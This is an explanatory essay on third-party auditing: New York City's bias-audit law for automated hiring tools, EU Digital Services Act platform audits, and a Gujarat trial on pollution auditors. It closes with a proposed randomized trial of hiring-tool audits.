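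The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. In the City of New York's worked example, a tool selects 95 of 226 Black men and 215 of 412 white men, the group with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio for Black men is (95/226) / (215/412) = 0.806, just above the four-fifths rule's threshold. If the tool had selected one fewer Black man, the ratio would have fallen below the threshold, to 0.797, but the employer could still have kept using the tool.

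For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison works badly for an employer that wants only the best few applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio would be 1, but if the employer interviews the top 20 and 15 are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

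The rules leave much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some past data, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses the omission.

### Exempt, or breaking the law?

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the CV tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equally is therefore exempt, even if the recruiter sees the score first and nearly always agrees with it.

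Few employers seem to think the law applies to them. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that tips and searches had turned up public audit results from only five companies. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The study can't show how many of these employers were breaking the law. Each of the roughly 95% with no audit on their websites might not use a tool at all, might use one as a minor factor, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues named "null compliance."

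A later, longer search had a similar result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for 18 months and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Some of that software may only store CVs, and not every large company hires in New York, so the true gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

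Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who had worked with the law and read the public comments on the draft rules. They found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool. Auditors said they had trouble getting data from clients and worried that the vague rules would let bad actors pick flattering data. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they help explain why so few audits appeared.

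Employers also have a reason to read the definition narrowly. The law preserves applicants' right to sue, and a rejected applicant could use a published impact ratio of 0.6 as evidence. Employers that decide they are exempt don't publish a ratio, and they face a risk only if someone checks whether the exemption applies.

One remedy would be to require every large employer in the city to declare whether it uses such a tool and how much weight it gives the output. Employers could still lie, but the city could punish a false declaration much more easily than silence.

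### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code.

The audits found disparities, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

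Wright and colleagues had reported that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, which sounds much more reassuring. Both figures can be right because each audit contains many ratios. The city's worked example has 23, three of which equal 1 by definition because they belong to the most selected group. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96^20). Some of the low ratios will be due to chance in small groups.

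Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In the city's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white ones, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. But it also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

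Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits revealed even less about a tool's effects. The rules let auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores would tend to show equal treatment however biased the tool was.

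Employers may also pool their data and share an audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Someone applying to JetBlue couldn't tell how much of JetBlue's report, if any, concerned the airline's own applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide unfairness completely. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for each kind of job, but the combined totals are 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the published ratio would be 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Pooling is one way this could happen.

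This evidence doesn't show whether the law changed how employers hire. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups reused data from the same period as the earlier report. The reports often didn't give the tool's version number, so a better ratio in the second year could mean a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data. Nobody seems to have compared whom employers interviewed before and after their first audit.

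### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP had relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). Applicants may not have known that a tool had rejected them, and those who did would have struggled to report it to the city. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's information line, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) mentions one caller who was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

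DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer posted the results. One company may account for several of these potential violations.

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore shows how carefully DCWP read those audits, but not how many employers failed to publish a required one.

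Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced 20% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so stricter enforcement would bring the firm business. They report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office. But it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to study why it got so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Declining these steps seems like a mistake, because applicants never see the tools, so an agency that relies on their complaints will learn very little.

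A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and each later one a fine of between $500 and $1,500. Every day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe as much as $374,000. But if it thought it had a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be at most $3,740, which is probably less than the price of an audit.

The chance of getting caught may now be rising. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It includes algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises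 enforcing existing laws. A council bill from May would create a city AI office with its own complaints portal. Public records of fines under Local Law 144 are still hard to find.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies much less room to argue that they are exempt, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these to have an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that the auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use.

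Under the Digital Services Act, the auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), which reproduces the relevant article, shows that an auditor who gives either of the last two must recommend specific measures and a timetable. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a duty on the platform to carry out the recommendations, though the Act lets a platform reject one if it explains why and describes what it did instead. Local Law 144 imposes no similar duty.

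The first audit reports came out in late 2024. It isn't clear how often auditors found that a platform had broken the law, because a tally of their verdicts is hard to find. The reference list in *Doing Audits Right* (2025) shows that few firms did the audits. EY alone audited Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest, Apple's App Store and several Google services.

This concentration makes it difficult to judge how far auditors disagree about method. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares four of the first reports, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. It looks at, among other things, whether platforms offer users a feed that doesn't depend on profiling them. But if EY were to pass Facebook on this and KPMG were to fail TikTok, the reason could be a difference between the platforms or between the auditors. Two firms would have to audit the same platform separately to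 find out, and no two seem to have done so. Brown's complaint that each firm had to write its own criteria suggests that they would often disagree.

Sampling is another likely source of disagreement, and *Doing Audits Right* concentrates on it. An auditor can't read every post a platform removes. If the auditor reads 100 removed posts and decides that the platform was wrong about ten, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. For a platform that removes ten million posts a month, that means between about 500,000 and 1.8 million mistakes a month. A second auditor with a different sample, or a different view of what the law allows, could easily report a figure twice as high.

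It is also hard to trace what regulators did with the reports. The Commission has opened formal proceedings against several platforms, but often before it had an audit to read. For example, it began a case against the shopping site Temu in October 2024, five months after designating it and well before Temu's first yearly audit was due. The Commission can demand documents from platforms directly, so it may not need the audits much, though they could still help it find problems it hasn't thought to look for.

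Platforms choose and pay their auditors. The Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits an audit firm to ten consecutive years with the same platform. The Gujarat trial offers some evidence on whether rules like these are enough to keep auditors honest.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and send a report to the state's pollution board. The rules were strict on paper. The board certified audit teams and rechecked their credentials every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

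The required audits still worked badly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, and the rest carried on as before. In the new system:

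- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work
- engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors whose readings had been closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000

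Near the end of the trial, engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Finding | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

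Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had mostly written down a number just below the limit, which was easy to invent and unlikely to attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where they were paid a fixed fee and might face a repeat visit, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors.

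About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air. It came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the pollution board saves its harshest penalties for them. A few extreme readings under the old system strongly affect the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

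The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. The bonus may have helped by itself, since reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat visits would help less if auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency.

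They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. One reason for caution is that Gujarat's pollution board was unusually willing to act. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, so factory owners had good reason to care what an honest auditor would write.

### Rechecking an AI audit without a meter

The repeat visits worked because a second engineer could measure the dust a chimney gave off. Some findings about AI can be checked in the same way. A second auditor could recalculate the CV tool's impact ratio from the applicants' records, or run the same 3,000 CVs through the tool. The maker would have to keep the audited version available, and small differences between the two auditors' results could be due to chance.

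Many other findings are judgments that can't be checked by repeating a measurement. Two auditors can honestly disagree about whether an employer's risk assessment is adequate. Paying auditors a bonus for matching a second auditor's opinion could do harm, because the safest way to earn it would be to guess what most auditors say. If most of them accept a superficial risk assessment, an auditor could earn the bonus by accepting it too.

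Planting faults in a system would give a known right answer to check the audit against. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need to do this because pollution varies enough by itself. For the CV tool, a regulator could have the maker prepare a copy that takes five points off anyone with a career break, and delete a week of the override log. An auditor who reported neither would have done a poor job, regardless of the written opinion. This method can test only for faults that somebody thought to plant, and it depends on the maker not tipping off the auditor.

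Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for frontier models. Gujarat had more willing audit firms than it needed, and all of them could measure the same few pollutants. Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors of hiring tools, which is probably enough for random assignment. For frontier models, a regulator would have only a handful of qualified groups to choose from, and a company might object to sharing its secrets with an auditor it didn't pick.

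### What a trial of AI audits would look like

Changing who pays the auditor would do little in New York now, because most employers never hire one. The EU avoids that problem because it decides itself which platforms must be audited, but it doesn't seem to repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, so nobody knows how many of their findings are wrong. Gujarat already had compulsory audits, numerical limits and a regulator that punished the worst offenders, which is probably why paying and checking auditors better helped so much there. A government that wants the same result for AI would need to decide who must be audited, who pays the auditor and what happens after a bad audit.

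Hiring tools would suit a trial, because researchers can count the applicants an employer interviews. A city could randomly divide covered employers into two groups. Employers in the first would hire their own auditors, as they do now. Employers in the second would pay a flat fee into a fund, and the city would assign their auditors, repeat a fifth of the tests and pay more for accurate work. To learn which change matters, the city could add a group whose employers choose their own auditors but still have tests repeated, and another with assigned auditors and no repeat tests.

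Researchers would then measure how often auditors reported a false result, and how many planted faults they found. To see whether conduct changed, they would track each group's interviews and job offers for a year. They could also send matched pairs of CVs. They should do this for all the employers in the trial, including any that refused an audit, as Duflo and colleagues did when they measured pollution at plants that had never filed a report. Otherwise the worst employers could drop out and make the audits look effective.

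The trial might not need to be very big. If the new system cut false results from 29% to 6%, roughly as in Gujarat, about 42 independent audits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An effect half as large would require about 210 in each group. Detecting a change in whom employers interview would probably take more, because hiring depends on many things besides the tool.

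The audits would have to be independent, though. Many employers also buy the same software, so if a vendor fixed its tool after an audit in one group, employers in the other group would also get the fix, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. The city could avoid this by assigning each vendor to a single group, but Gerchick and colleagues found only 22 vendors in the published audits, so New York would first have to find more of the employers that have published nothing.
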